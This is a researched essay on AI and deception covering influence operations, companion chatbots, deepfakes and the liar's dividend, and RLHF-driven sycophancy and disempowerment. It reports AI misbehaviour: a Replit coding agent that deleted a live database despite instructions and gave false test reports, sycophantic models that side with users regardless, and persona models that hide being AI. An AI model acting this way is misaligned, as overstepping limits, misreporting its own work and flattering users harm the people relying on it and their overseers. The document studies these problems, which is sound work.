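
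AI has made a new kind of deception possible. Swindlers could always pose as reporters, but until recently a person had to write the emails, so a fluent, relevant reply was good evidence that somebody had read your message and could remember it, care about it or feel ashamed of misusing it. Several details gave "Chen" away, but whoever runs such a bot could fix them all in an afternoon.

Someone who answers a bot's questions carefully, but from a false premise about who will use the answers, is still reasoning well. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that deception always circumvents a person's rational decision-making, which seems too strong for this case.

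Whether a system discloses that it is a machine depends heavily on its instructions. *Self transparency failures in expert persona LLMs* reports an experiment in which models played human experts. The models often failed to disclose that they were AI, even when told to prioritise honesty. Telling them to answer honestly if asked about their true nature raised disclosure from 23.7% to 65.8% of replies. A company that leaves out such an instruction may therefore deceive its customers unintentionally.

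### What happened

The other operation in OpenAI's October report was Russian. Its operators used ChatGPT to fabricate evidence, creating fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. They mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, though some of the activity seemed to target politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. Some of the fakes circulated online, and at least some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

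The operators also ran a front organisation, the Social Research Center, apparently through an invented woman called "Mia Clark". The organisation employed people in Latin America who seem not to have known they were working for Russians. These employees, not ChatGPT, produced most of the organisation's original content. Their research may have been accurate, but it lent credibility to an organisation that lied about who controlled it. The employees were also deceived about who was speaking to them.

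Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that OpenAI rated this operation Category 5 on the Breakout Scale, which uses six categories to measure how far an operation reaches. It was the first operation in that category that OpenAI had disrupted. CFR's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* describes another Russian campaign of 2026, which promoted a self-described expert community called the International Burke Institute. Most of its posts got few views, and OpenAI rated it at the low end of Category 3.

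The amount of AI output is therefore a poor guide to the harm. The most successful of these operations relied heavily on human staff, and the mass-produced comments mostly went unread. This comparison calls for caution because OpenAI can describe only the operations it has caught, and much of what it knows about the Russian one comes from reports the operators wrote for a superior they had reason to impress. The official denials are better evidence of reach, because the operators didn't write them.

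People have forged documents for centuries, so AI mostly makes forgery faster and cheaper. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope* argues that fabricated clinical evidence creates a distinct kind of vulnerability, because doctors can no longer rely on what they have learned to see. That loss is serious, but the deception itself is of a familiar kind. Whether fakes also make people doubt genuine evidence is a separate question about trust.

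### What the system itself is doing

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out an AI coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database, although he had told it not to make changes. By his public account, the agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and recovered it. He also complained that the agent had covered up bugs with fake data and false reports about its tests.

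The agent's two falsehoods don't fit the definitions equally well. Saying that the data was gone for good brought the agent no obvious reward, and could have been an error or a confident guess. The false test reports fit Park and colleagues' definition better if training rewarded the agent for appearing to pass tests. An auditor who can't establish this could use the broader concept in *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing generative AI. That concept covers any material misrepresentation in a conversation, including claims about the system's own actions, access or status that go beyond the evidence, so it includes both falsehoods whatever caused them.

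An AI agent both does a job and writes the report on it, so unlike earlier tools, it can give a false but plausible account of its own work. The person reading the report often delegated the job because she couldn't do it herself. On Ryder's ranking, a false report is deep damage because she would use the report to find the mistake. The obvious protection is a log that the agent can't edit.

Simon identifies a related confusion caused by search tools that generate text. Someone searching her email reasonably assumes that whatever she finds already existed. If the tool composed it in response to her search, she may misremember her own correspondence.

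### A companion that says "I missed you"

A woman who knows her companion app is software opens it after a week away, and it tells her, "I missed you." People disagree about whether this deceives her.

One view is that the line is fiction, and no more a lie than an actor's declaration of love. She knows she is talking to an AI, and people cry at films without thinking anyone has died. Park and colleagues report a suggestion by Murray Shanahan and others that language models play roles instead of believing what they say. She could be playing along, in what Klenk (2025) calls an "as-if" social relationship. On this view, someone who objects to the line is patronising her.

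The opposing view is that she can know it is software, play along, and still be wrong about whether it cares. Simon points out that users of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, credited it with empathy even when they knew it was a simple program. In *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026) take up Simone Natale's idea that people can be involved in their own deception, and suggest adding friction to such conversations to protect users.

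Simon says flatly that current AI has no empathy or consciousness. Others are less sure, but "I missed you" is doubtful even if machines can have feelings. Most chatbots process nothing about a user between conversations, so nothing happened during her week away that could count as missing her.

The definitions give different answers. For Park and colleagues, bringing her back is an outcome other than the truth, so the question is whether lines like this regularly produce false beliefs. Tarsney's account makes the question measurable. Suppose that after reading about how the app works, she would put the chance that it misses her at 2%. Months of such remarks have deceived her if they move her estimate to 20%, even if she still says that it is only software, but not if it stays at 2%. Ryder's ranking draws attention to the app's reply when she asks "Did you really?" An honest answer lets her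 correct a mistake, while "Of course I did" makes that harder.

The fiction view is right about users whose beliefs don't change, but it is a poor general defence for the company, which rarely knows whose beliefs have changed. An actor also stops performing when the play ends, whereas the app may use the same affectionate voice to remind a user that her subscription is about to expire. Researchers could ask users who know that their companion is software whether it would be hurt if they cancelled. If some keep paying partly to spare its feelings, they no longer treat its affection as fiction.

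A notice in the terms of service would do little for those users. In discussing chatbots' factual claims, *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* similarly objects that companies describe their products in human terms and then warn users in notices that are easy to miss. It would be better for the app to drop the role whenever someone sincerely asks about its feelings. Judging by the experiment with expert personas, its developers would have to explicitly instruct it to do this and then check that it does. Users could still become attached to the app, since attachment doesn't require a false belief.

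## Loss of well-placed trust

Forgeries can harm people who never see them. Suppose a care worker films her manager hitting a resident and shows the video to the resident's family. The manager says AI made it. The family have seen plenty of convincing fakes, so they don't know whom to believe, and the resident stays in the home. Nobody forged the video, but other people's forgeries helped the manager escape blame, and the care worker lost the credibility her evidence deserved.

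### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will work. Trust usually involves more. A family will be annoyed if their mother's stairlift breaks, but they will feel betrayed if the staff caring for her mistreat her. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, philosophers disagree about how trust relates to reliance, belief and obligation. A simple definition is enough for judging evidence. To trust a source is to rely on it to be honest and competent about some matter, and a source is trustworthy if it is both.

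In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill wants more trust in the trustworthy and less in everyone else. She rejects the popular aim of simply increasing trust, since the people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff had too much of it. In another lecture, Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she adds that trust is valuable to those who place it only if they place it well, although misplaced trust can be very valuable to swindlers.

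The harm is a worse match between trust and trustworthiness, which can come from believing bad sources (including a chatbot's personal advice) or from doubting good ones. Falling trust is not in itself a harm, since people who stop believing anonymous clips on a site full of fakes are probably better off.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

A viewer who watches 100 videos, 10 of them fake, could believe them all, doubt them all or try to sort them by eye. An experiment by Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, gives a realistic success rate for sorting. They showed 36 short, silent clips, half of them real, to 87 people with no professional experience of AI or video production. The participants correctly identified 64% of the real clips but only 43% of those that AI had generated from a text description. The table applies these rates to the 100 videos, and then to a later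 time when half the videos are fake.

| Viewer's approach | 10 fakes: fakes she believes | 10 fakes: real videos she doubts | 50 fakes: fakes she believes | 50 fakes: real videos she doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | 10 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Doubts everything | 0 | 90 | 0 | 50 |
| Sorts by eye (average) | 5.7 | 32.4 | 28.5 | 18 |

If 10 of 100 videos are fake, a viewer who sorts them by eye makes about 38 mistakes, nearly four times as many as if she believed them all, and 88% of the videos she rejects are real. If believing a fake is as bad as rejecting a real video, sorting is better than both believing everything and rejecting everything only when between 46 and 52 of the 100 videos are fake.

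The two kinds of mistake rarely matter equally. Believing a faked call from a bank can cost someone her savings, which is far worse than doubting a real holiday clip. The rates may also be too pessimistic for everyday use, because half the clips in the experiment were fake, which may have made people more suspicious than they would be at home, and the clips had no captions or sources. If captions and sources do help, that is a good reason to judge videos by where they came from instead of how they look. The family could ask the care worker for the original file or for the names of others on shift.

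### The liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call what the manager gained the "liar's dividend". As the Brennan Center explains their theory, a guilty person who dismisses real evidence as fake becomes more believable as people learn more about realistic deepfakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the dividend as the probability viewers give to a genuine recording being fake, which rises with how common they think fakes are. If the family think one such video in ten is fake and have nothing else to go on, they will give the manager's denial a 10% chance of being true, rising to 50% if they think half are fake.

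The denial doesn't always have to convince anyone to be useful. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a military commander who faces a video of himself giving an unlawful order and claims that someone cloned his voice. Even if the judges at an international criminal court eventually reject the claim, raising it can help him in the proceedings.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the largest test, a set of five experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants learned about a real scandal in which a former politician made an offensive remark. In four of the experiments, they then saw either no response or an invented statement in which the politician called the story false. In one version of the statement, the politician said that it is hard to know what is true these days, and in another, the politician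 blamed political opponents.

Both versions worked against written reports. Averaged across experiments, the first raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations and the second by 0.21. In one experiment, 44% of people who saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a denial. Opposition softened even among supporters of the other party.

Two of the experiments also used video, which gave four comparisons. Only one showed a reliable gain in support. Blaming opponents had not worked in February 2021 but raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022. Schiff and colleagues suggest that more people had heard of deepfakes by then, or that the midterm elections had made voters more partisan.

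A later experiment did find a liar's dividend for video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany genuine footage of one of two American politicians slurring a speech, with the claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale, they rated the two politicians' leadership at 4.39 and 4.07 when the politicians lied, and at 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised. Participants who read the false claim were also more likely to think the video had been manipulated.

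The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different comparisons. Schiff and colleagues compared a false denial of a video with silence, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology, which confirms the accusation. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore be a penalty for confessing. In Grohmann and colleagues' analysis, doubt about the video accounted for only about a sixth of the effect. Their participants were mostly students who didn't know the politicians. Their experiment shows that a false deepfake claim can make people doubt real footage, but not that it works better than saying nothing.

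### Do fakes make people doubt real footage?

Fakes might also create doubt even when no guilty person is denying anything. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) split 100 people into two groups. One group first watched AI videos and the other watched real ones, then both watched more real videos. The group that started with AI videos reported more doubt about the later videos and less confidence in their own judgement, even though the researchers had clearly disclosed which videos were AI-generated.

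Warnings can have a similar effect. In *Echoes of Doubt* (2025), Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues showed some of their 897 Canadian participants short videos explaining how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation or art. These participants then called more news items false, but they were no better at telling true from false. The experiment measured the two separately, which matters because people who call everything false will catch more fakes but also reject true news.

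Practice with examples looks more promising. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) reports that a little training raised people's accuracy on AI images from 42% to 56% and on real ones from 78% to 82%. The training made people better at telling the two apart, whereas the Canadian warnings only made people more suspicious.

It is less clear that people now doubt images by default, and they may overstate how suspicious they are. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) notes that several earlier studies found that people tend to accept material as authentic. In *Bridging the Gap*, by contrast, 70% of one group and 89% of another said that when unsure, they tend to assume an image is AI-generated. But they had recognised real images far more often than fake ones, so in practice they leaned towards acceptance. Sarfraz and colleagues also report a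 general bias towards assuming that videos are synthetic, but exactly half of their clips were AI-generated, and their figures imply that viewers answered "AI" slightly less than half the time. Viewers did badly only on real footage of natural scenery, judging about 48% of it correctly.

### Labels, signatures and AI-written messages

Labels would help most if they covered all AI-generated content, but platforms miss much of it. *Unspectacular Feed*, a research review by LeeYouk (2026), describes an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues. The platforms labelled 61% of test uploads that carried standard signals of AI origin, and 33% of a sample of deepfakes that experts had identified. The absence of a label can also mislead people. LeeYouk reports an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues in which participants treated labels about an image's origin as evidence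 of whether the accompanying claim was true. The labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI images, but they also made people more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images and less willing to believe true claims illustrated with labelled AI images.

The alternative is to mark real recordings by having the camera attach a digital signature that reveals later changes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that once most authentic recordings carry a signature, people will reasonably become more suspicious of those without one. A newspaper can buy cameras that sign recordings, but the care worker may have an old phone, and the manager could then deny her video more easily than before.

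Admitting to AI use in written messages makes readers trust the writer less. LeeYouk cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, whether or not disclosure was compulsory. Research by Altay and Gilardi linked distrust of headlines labelled as AI-generated to an assumption that AI had done all the work. Some of this distrust may be well placed. Part of the purpose of a condolence letter is to show that somebody took the trouble to write it, and a letter from a chatbot is weaker evidence of that. But a writer who used AI only to correct her grammar is distrusted just as much if readers assume AI wrote everything, and she can avoid this by not disclosing it. One creator whom LeeYouk interviewed had used AI to extend magazine images without saying so, considering the edits minor and worrying that a label would make people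 scroll past. These studies mostly concern AI use that readers know about, so they are only indirect evidence of how readers respond when they merely suspect a message was written with AI.

### Trust as a shared resource

Deception can damage trust in the same way that overfishing depletes a shared stock of fish. Each boat keeps its whole catch, while all the boats suffer as the stock shrinks. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), which is about false findings in science, compares easily made, convincing fakes to printing money, because each fake reduces the value of looking convincing.

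Suppose viewers can't tell the 100 videos apart but know that 90 are real, so they give each one a 90% chance of being real. If a forger adds another fake, 90 of 101 are real and the chance falls to about 89.1%. The forger gains a video that viewers consider 89% likely to be real, and each honest poster loses 0.9 of a percentage point. Together, the honest posters lose 80 points, and the makers of the older fakes lose the other 9. The forger's credibility comes entirely from other people, mostly honest ones, but nobody loses enough to make a complaint worthwhile.

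This calculation assumes that viewers treat every source alike, but a source they can recognise as reliable may even gain from the confusion. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested this with 17,199 people, mostly subscribers, who took a quiz from the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. One group tried to spot AI-generated pictures and got 28% of the answers right. The other guessed where news photographs came from and got 88% right. The AI quiz made people more worried about misinformation and slightly less trusting of news outlets, including the newspaper. Yet people who took it visited the newspaper's site 2.5% more often than the other group over the next three days, and about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions five months later.

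The readers came to trust the newspaper a little less and rely on it a little more. This makes sense if they thought other sources had got worse faster. The result is encouraging for established newspapers, but nearly all of the readers already subscribed to one and trusted it. A care worker with a single video has no such reputation.

### Has AI damaged trust at all?

The World Economic Forum named AI-generated disinformation as the top global risk for 2024, when more than two billion people in 50 countries could vote. Trust did not suddenly collapse afterwards. Sceptics such as Simon, Altay and Mercier had argued in 2023 that AI was unlikely to greatly increase the amount, quality or personalisation of disinformation, and other researchers have found that people encounter less disinformation online than many assume.

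Distrust also has older causes. In the experiments by Schiff and colleagues, the last of which ran in the month ChatGPT came out, only 23% to 33% of people who had seen no false denial said they trusted the media. Denying evidence is an older tactic too, and *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) describes the liar's dividend as an extension of the "Some Other Dude Did It" defence. A simple denial may work about as well as a claim of misinformation. When Schiff and colleagues compared the two as responses to written scandals, the difference in support was too small to be reliable.

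The sceptics are right about the predicted collapse, but their evidence is weaker against a gradual loss. Most of it predates today's video generators, and the amount of AI disinformation has grown in at least some propaganda campaigns. The fact-checking charity Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* examined 112 false or misleading items from January 2025 to March 2026, which people had seen tens of millions of times in total. The charity judged that 46 of them had caused or could cause substantial harm, such as unrest or fraud. It selected these examples, so they don't show how common such material is. Average trust is also the wrong measure, because it can stay level while people believe more fakes and doubt more genuine evidence.

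A better measure would be an annual test, using both text and video, of how often people believe genuine items and how often they believe fakes, with the sources visible as they would be online. People could always invent a written story, so if AI is causing the loss of trust, belief in genuine video should fall faster than belief in genuine text. If the cause is general distrust of politicians and the media, both should fall together.

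Researchers could also repeat the 2021 and 2022 video experiments with comparable clips, well away from an election, and add a group that sees a plain denial. If calling a video a deepfake now helps politicians more than either silence or a plain denial, awareness of AI is the likely reason. If it helps more than silence but no more than a plain denial, politicians are benefiting from denial itself, which is an old tactic.

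## Distorted judgement and loss of autonomy

An AI assistant can distort someone's judgement without stating a falsehood or pursuing a hidden goal. The woman who had quarrelled with her friend wanted a second opinion, but her assistant agreed with her too readily. If she goes on to consult it about everything, she may also lose some of her autonomy, meaning her ability to judge and act by her own values.

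### How training on approval produces sycophancy

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers commonly train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People are shown pairs of replies and pick the one they prefer, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developers then train the language model to give more of the replies that the reward model scores highly, while limiting how much its behaviour changes.

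Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this process increases agreement with a user's false beliefs. In their idealised version, the trained assistant answers prompt x with reply y with probability

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where

- π₀ is the probability of that reply before this training
- r is the score from the reward model
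- β is how hard the training pushes towards high scores
- Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

High-scoring replies become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, so any trait that is unusually common among the high scorers spreads.

This training can turn a mild bias in the people comparing replies into a large bias in the assistant. Suppose that before training, an assistant agrees with a user's mistake in 40% of its replies and corrects it in the other 60%, and that people prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time. In the standard model of such comparisons, agreement then scores about 0.41 higher than correction (the natural logarithm of 60/40). If replies of the same kind all get the same score, training with a strength of β = 1 raises agreement from 40% to 50%, and β = 5 raises it to 84%. Agreement can increase even if corrections score better on average,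 because strong training favours the highest-scoring replies, and these may be a few charming ones that agree with the user.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the score used in training, just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement. They define sycophancy as agreement with something false, so the remedy suits questions about arithmetic better than questions about quarrels, where the developer often can't tell who is right.

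In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. The trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on much the same approval that the training had rewarded.

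### How often assistants flatter

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* uses three sets of questions. In one set, models sided with 51% of Reddit posters whom the community had faulted. On ordinary requests for advice, human replies endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the eleven models endorsed it 48 percentage points more often on average. On statements describing harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

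The 47% figure is less alarming than it looks, because Cheng and colleagues counted only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the act. A typical model gave about 1,430 such replies to 6,560 statements, so clear endorsements made up roughly a tenth of all replies. Other replies may still have helped the user or implied approval, which the 47% doesn't measure.

Much of the flattery is mild. The Decoder describes a user who hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was all right. The top human reply was that visitors to such parks should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the user's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

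Those models date from 2025 or earlier. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) tested newer ones, though not the most capable of late 2026. They used *ELEPHANT*, a benchmark from Cheng's group that measures four behaviours: validating the user, softening criticism, accepting the user's framing, and siding with the user in a conflict, whichever side they are on. They compared each company's consumer app with the interface it sells to developers, which researchers normally test because it is easier to automate.

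| Model | Sycophantic in the consumer app | Sycophantic through the developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

For three of the four, researchers who test only the developer interface would underestimate what the public gets. The cause may be hidden instructions that make the apps warmer, but the experiment couldn't isolate their effect.

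These percentages count good manners as well as serious faults. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) reports that when researchers rewrote human replies to sound more receptive without changing the verdict, the replies' sycophancy scores rose. A friend who says "I can see why you were hurt, but you owe her an apology" would therefore score badly. The fourth behaviour is the clearest fault. Klem and Peters tested for it by giving each model both parties' versions of a dispute and checking whether it told each of them that they were not at fault. In one example, a model cleared a 15-year-old who was angry that her mother had gone out without making dinner, and then cleared the mother. DeepSeek did this in 82.3% of disputes through the developer interface and 43% in the app. Even this test is imperfect, because the model had to answer "at fault" or "not at fault", and someone who thought neither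 party was to blame would also clear both.

The choice of measure can change the result greatly. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophancy in only 9% of real conversations in which users asked Claude, its assistant, what to do in their own lives. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality, and Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when users argued with it. Anthropic looked for failures to push back or speak frankly across all kinds of requests, whereas Klem and Peters used disputes in which most users deserved criticism.

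Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship problems based on the ways users push back. In conversations where earlier versions had flattered people, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic on relationship questions about half as often as its predecessor. Other changes to the model may have contributed, and an Anthropic model graded the responses. Still, the result suggests that developers can reduce flattery considerably by measuring it and training against it.

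### What flattery does to decisions

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people (an earlier preprint covered two of them, with 1,604). In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a Reddit dispute where the community had faulted the poster, and read a reply that sided with either the poster or the community. In the third, they talked to a model about a real quarrel of their own. The table compares people who got sycophantic replies with people who got critical ones.

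| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply warm or neutral in tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real quarrel, live conversation | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The sycophantic replies had much the same effect whether they were warm or neutral, and whether participants thought a person or an AI had written them, even though participants trusted the supposed AI less. A notice that advice comes from a machine would therefore probably do little good. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones.

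Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to come back for advice. They often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair". Some of them liked the replies because they took them for impartial opinions, which weakens the defence that users simply like what they are getting.

The live experiment is the most realistic, but it can't show whose judgement was distorted, because nobody had established who was at fault in the quarrels. Some of the extra confidence may have been justified, and making up isn't always wise. None of the three experiments included people who received no advice, so the gap could arise because flattery discouraged apologies, because criticism encouraged them, or both. If the woman's alternative was candid advice, which she could reasonably expect, these results suggest that flattery made her less likely to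 call her friend, but they don't show that she would have done better to consult nobody.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), about 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary assistant, to one told to be more sycophantic, or, for comparison, to none. If flattery pushes people further in the direction they already lean, those who lean opposite ways should end up further apart.

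The ordinary assistant was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but it still brought the two camps 0.22 standard deviations closer together. The more sycophantic version reduced this effect but didn't push the camps further apart than having no conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted the opposite. The most likely explanation is that even slanted advice contained useful facts, and that people who expect flattery adjust for it.

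An assistant can help less with a quarrel than with an investment. It can explain an investment to someone who has never made one, but all its information about the friend comes from the woman. The reassuring result about money may therefore not extend to relationships. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment on real quarrels with a comparison group that talks to nobody, especially if they also asked the other party what happened.

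The two teams' findings also differ on what users want. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic assistant less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. But the ordinary one was already agreeable, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with disapproval, so users may want some agreement but not ever more of it. A comparison of 102 other models found no trend towards greater sycophancy, which is consistent with this.

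### Situational disempowerment

Flattery mainly affects what people believe about themselves and others. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, describe a wider loss that they call situational disempowerment. It happens to the extent that a person's

1. beliefs about reality are inaccurate
2. value judgements are inauthentic, meaning that they don't reflect her own values
3. actions are out of line with her values.

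In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might persuade her that the site is scrubland when it is home to endangered species. She might instead know the facts but come under pressure, without noticing, to think that economic needs should override protecting nature. Or she might know the facts and care about the forest, but have no time to write to the planners, and send a comment drafted by the assistant that doesn't express her position.

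The team used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so they mainly measured *potential* for disempowerment. This potential can exist without harm. For example, patients depend on a good doctor for treatment and for their understanding of their own health, but she does them no harm.

| Kind of distortion | What counts as potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
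|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms or fails to correct a distorted view | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user hands moral judgements over to the assistant | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions or words that express her values | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

The team looked for actual harm in moderate as well as severe cases, so the last two columns do not show that most severe cases ended in harm. Moderate or severe potential for harm appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

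Distorted beliefs came mostly from the assistant validating what users already thought, and rarely from it making things up. Some of these beliefs were delusions, which raise separate questions about psychological injury. In the clearest cases of distorted action, people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once, typically with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

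Sharma and colleagues allow that distortion of value judgements may happen even though its cell is empty. Their method detects it only if the user recognises the harm and mentions it in the same conversation, and people may take years to notice such a change or never notice it. The method is therefore least able to detect the most complete changes, since someone who has fully adopted an assistant's values has no reason to regret the change. Their separate analysis of user-rated conversations does include approval figures for actual value-judgement distortion, so the classifier apparently flagged some cases there.

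Potential also differs from risk because it doesn't specify how likely harm is. A woman who asks Claude to judge every quarrel gives it an opportunity to replace her values with its own. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to ask people like her about their values before they start relying on Claude this way, and again months later.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, and this held for all three kinds of harm. But approval was well below average where users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't fit their values. People seem to dislike the harm when they recognise it, but they usually rate the conversation before they do.

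Preference training doesn't necessarily make the problem worse. In the same study, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies chose among up to 32 candidate answers to prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. The share of disempowering answers hardly changed. The reward model did better than raw thumbs-up ratings would suggest, but it gave little protection.

### Is following good advice a loss of autonomy?

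Sharma and colleagues say explicitly that deferring to someone is not in itself disempowering. Suppose the assistant tells the woman that she was unfair and should call her friend. She calls, and she has always cared about being fair to her friends. Her belief is accurate, and her judgement and action both reflect her values, so she is not disempowered under their definition.

Their measurements are stricter than their definition. In the test of the reward model, a direct answer to someone who asked the AI to make a moral judgement for them counted as disempowering, while referring them back to their own values did not. The team found that the grader sometimes rated otherwise identical advice differently depending on whether it included a phrase such as "but you know best". An assistant could flatter the woman, add that only she can decide, and appear to respect her autonomy while leaving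 her with a distorted view of the quarrel. Frank advice with reasons she can examine would serve her better.

The definition also has a weakness in the other direction. A man might ask an assistant what to do about everything and obey without thinking. As long as the assistant is accurate and knows his values well, he holds true beliefs and acts as his values require, so the definition doesn't count him as disempowered. Most people would still say he had lost some autonomy. Sharma and colleagues accept this kind of gap because they set out to measure what happens to people, not what they are capable of.

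If autonomy is an ability, assessing it requires asking what a person would do if the advice were bad. Researchers could have people write down their priorities for a low-stakes choice, such as planning a trip, and then give some of them a recommendation that conflicts with those priorities. People who notice the conflict and object are still using their own judgement, however much advice they take. If they instead accept the recommendation and say that it suits them perfectly, their autonomy is impaired, even if their usual assistant never misleads them.

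### Who decides which values are authentic?

Sharma and colleagues take values to be deep principles that guide someone across many situations, and think people have to discover these for themselves. They therefore object to an assistant substituting its own values for the user's, even with good intentions.

In the study, however, another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read each conversation and judged whether the user had acted against values that usually went unstated. Its best evidence was the user's regret, which isn't always reliable. A man might send his brother a frank message, get an angry reply and write "it wasn't me". The message may have misrepresented him, or he may have finally said what he thought and regretted it only because his brother got angry.

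As with the saver who became a speculator, past values aren't a safe test either, because people can have good reasons to outgrow them. Her judgement about the forest is inauthentic because she comes under pressure without noticing it, and someone can check that without knowing what her "true" values are.

An assistant's maker is poorly placed to decide this question, because it can always say that users who adopted the views it encouraged were discovering themselves. Under a better procedure, users would say in advance which considerations matter to them, later see how their judgements had changed and what the assistant had said along the way, and have a chance to object. Their approval alone wouldn't be enough, just as Bob's wasn't after he came to believe conspiracy theories, so outsiders would need to check whether the assistant had described the alternatives to them fairly.

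### Do people lose moral skill?

Shannon Vallor's term "moral deskilling" refers to the loss of moral skills through lack of practice. A woman who quarrels with a friend can get better at handling quarrels by imagining her friend's side, deciding what to do, and finding out whether she was right. If an AI assistant decides for her each time, she gets less of that practice, even when its decisions are good.

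People can lose a skill without losing autonomy. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who have GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars. They count deskilling as disempowering only when the lost skill is needed to see the world accurately, sense what matters or act on it. Moral judgement clearly qualifies. A sailor can check that GPS has brought him to the right harbour, but the woman needs some moral judgement of her own to tell whether the assistant has advised her well.

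The evidence is much weaker than the argument. Cheng and colleagues measured people's views immediately after a single exchange, which shows influence but not a lasting loss of skill. Some heavy users of Claude said things like "I can't think for myself", but they may have turned to it because they were already struggling. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings after advice than less frequent users did. We would expect the opposite if regular use left people more open to flattery. But the frequent users were self-selected, and the decisions were mostly about money.

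The harm also depends on what the assistant replaces. Someone who would otherwise have thought the problem through loses practice at doing so, while someone who would have phoned a sister who always takes her side may lose none. In Anthropic's study, 22% of people asking for guidance mentioned that they had also turned to family, friends, professionals or other sources. The company notes that transcripts can't show whom the others would have asked instead.

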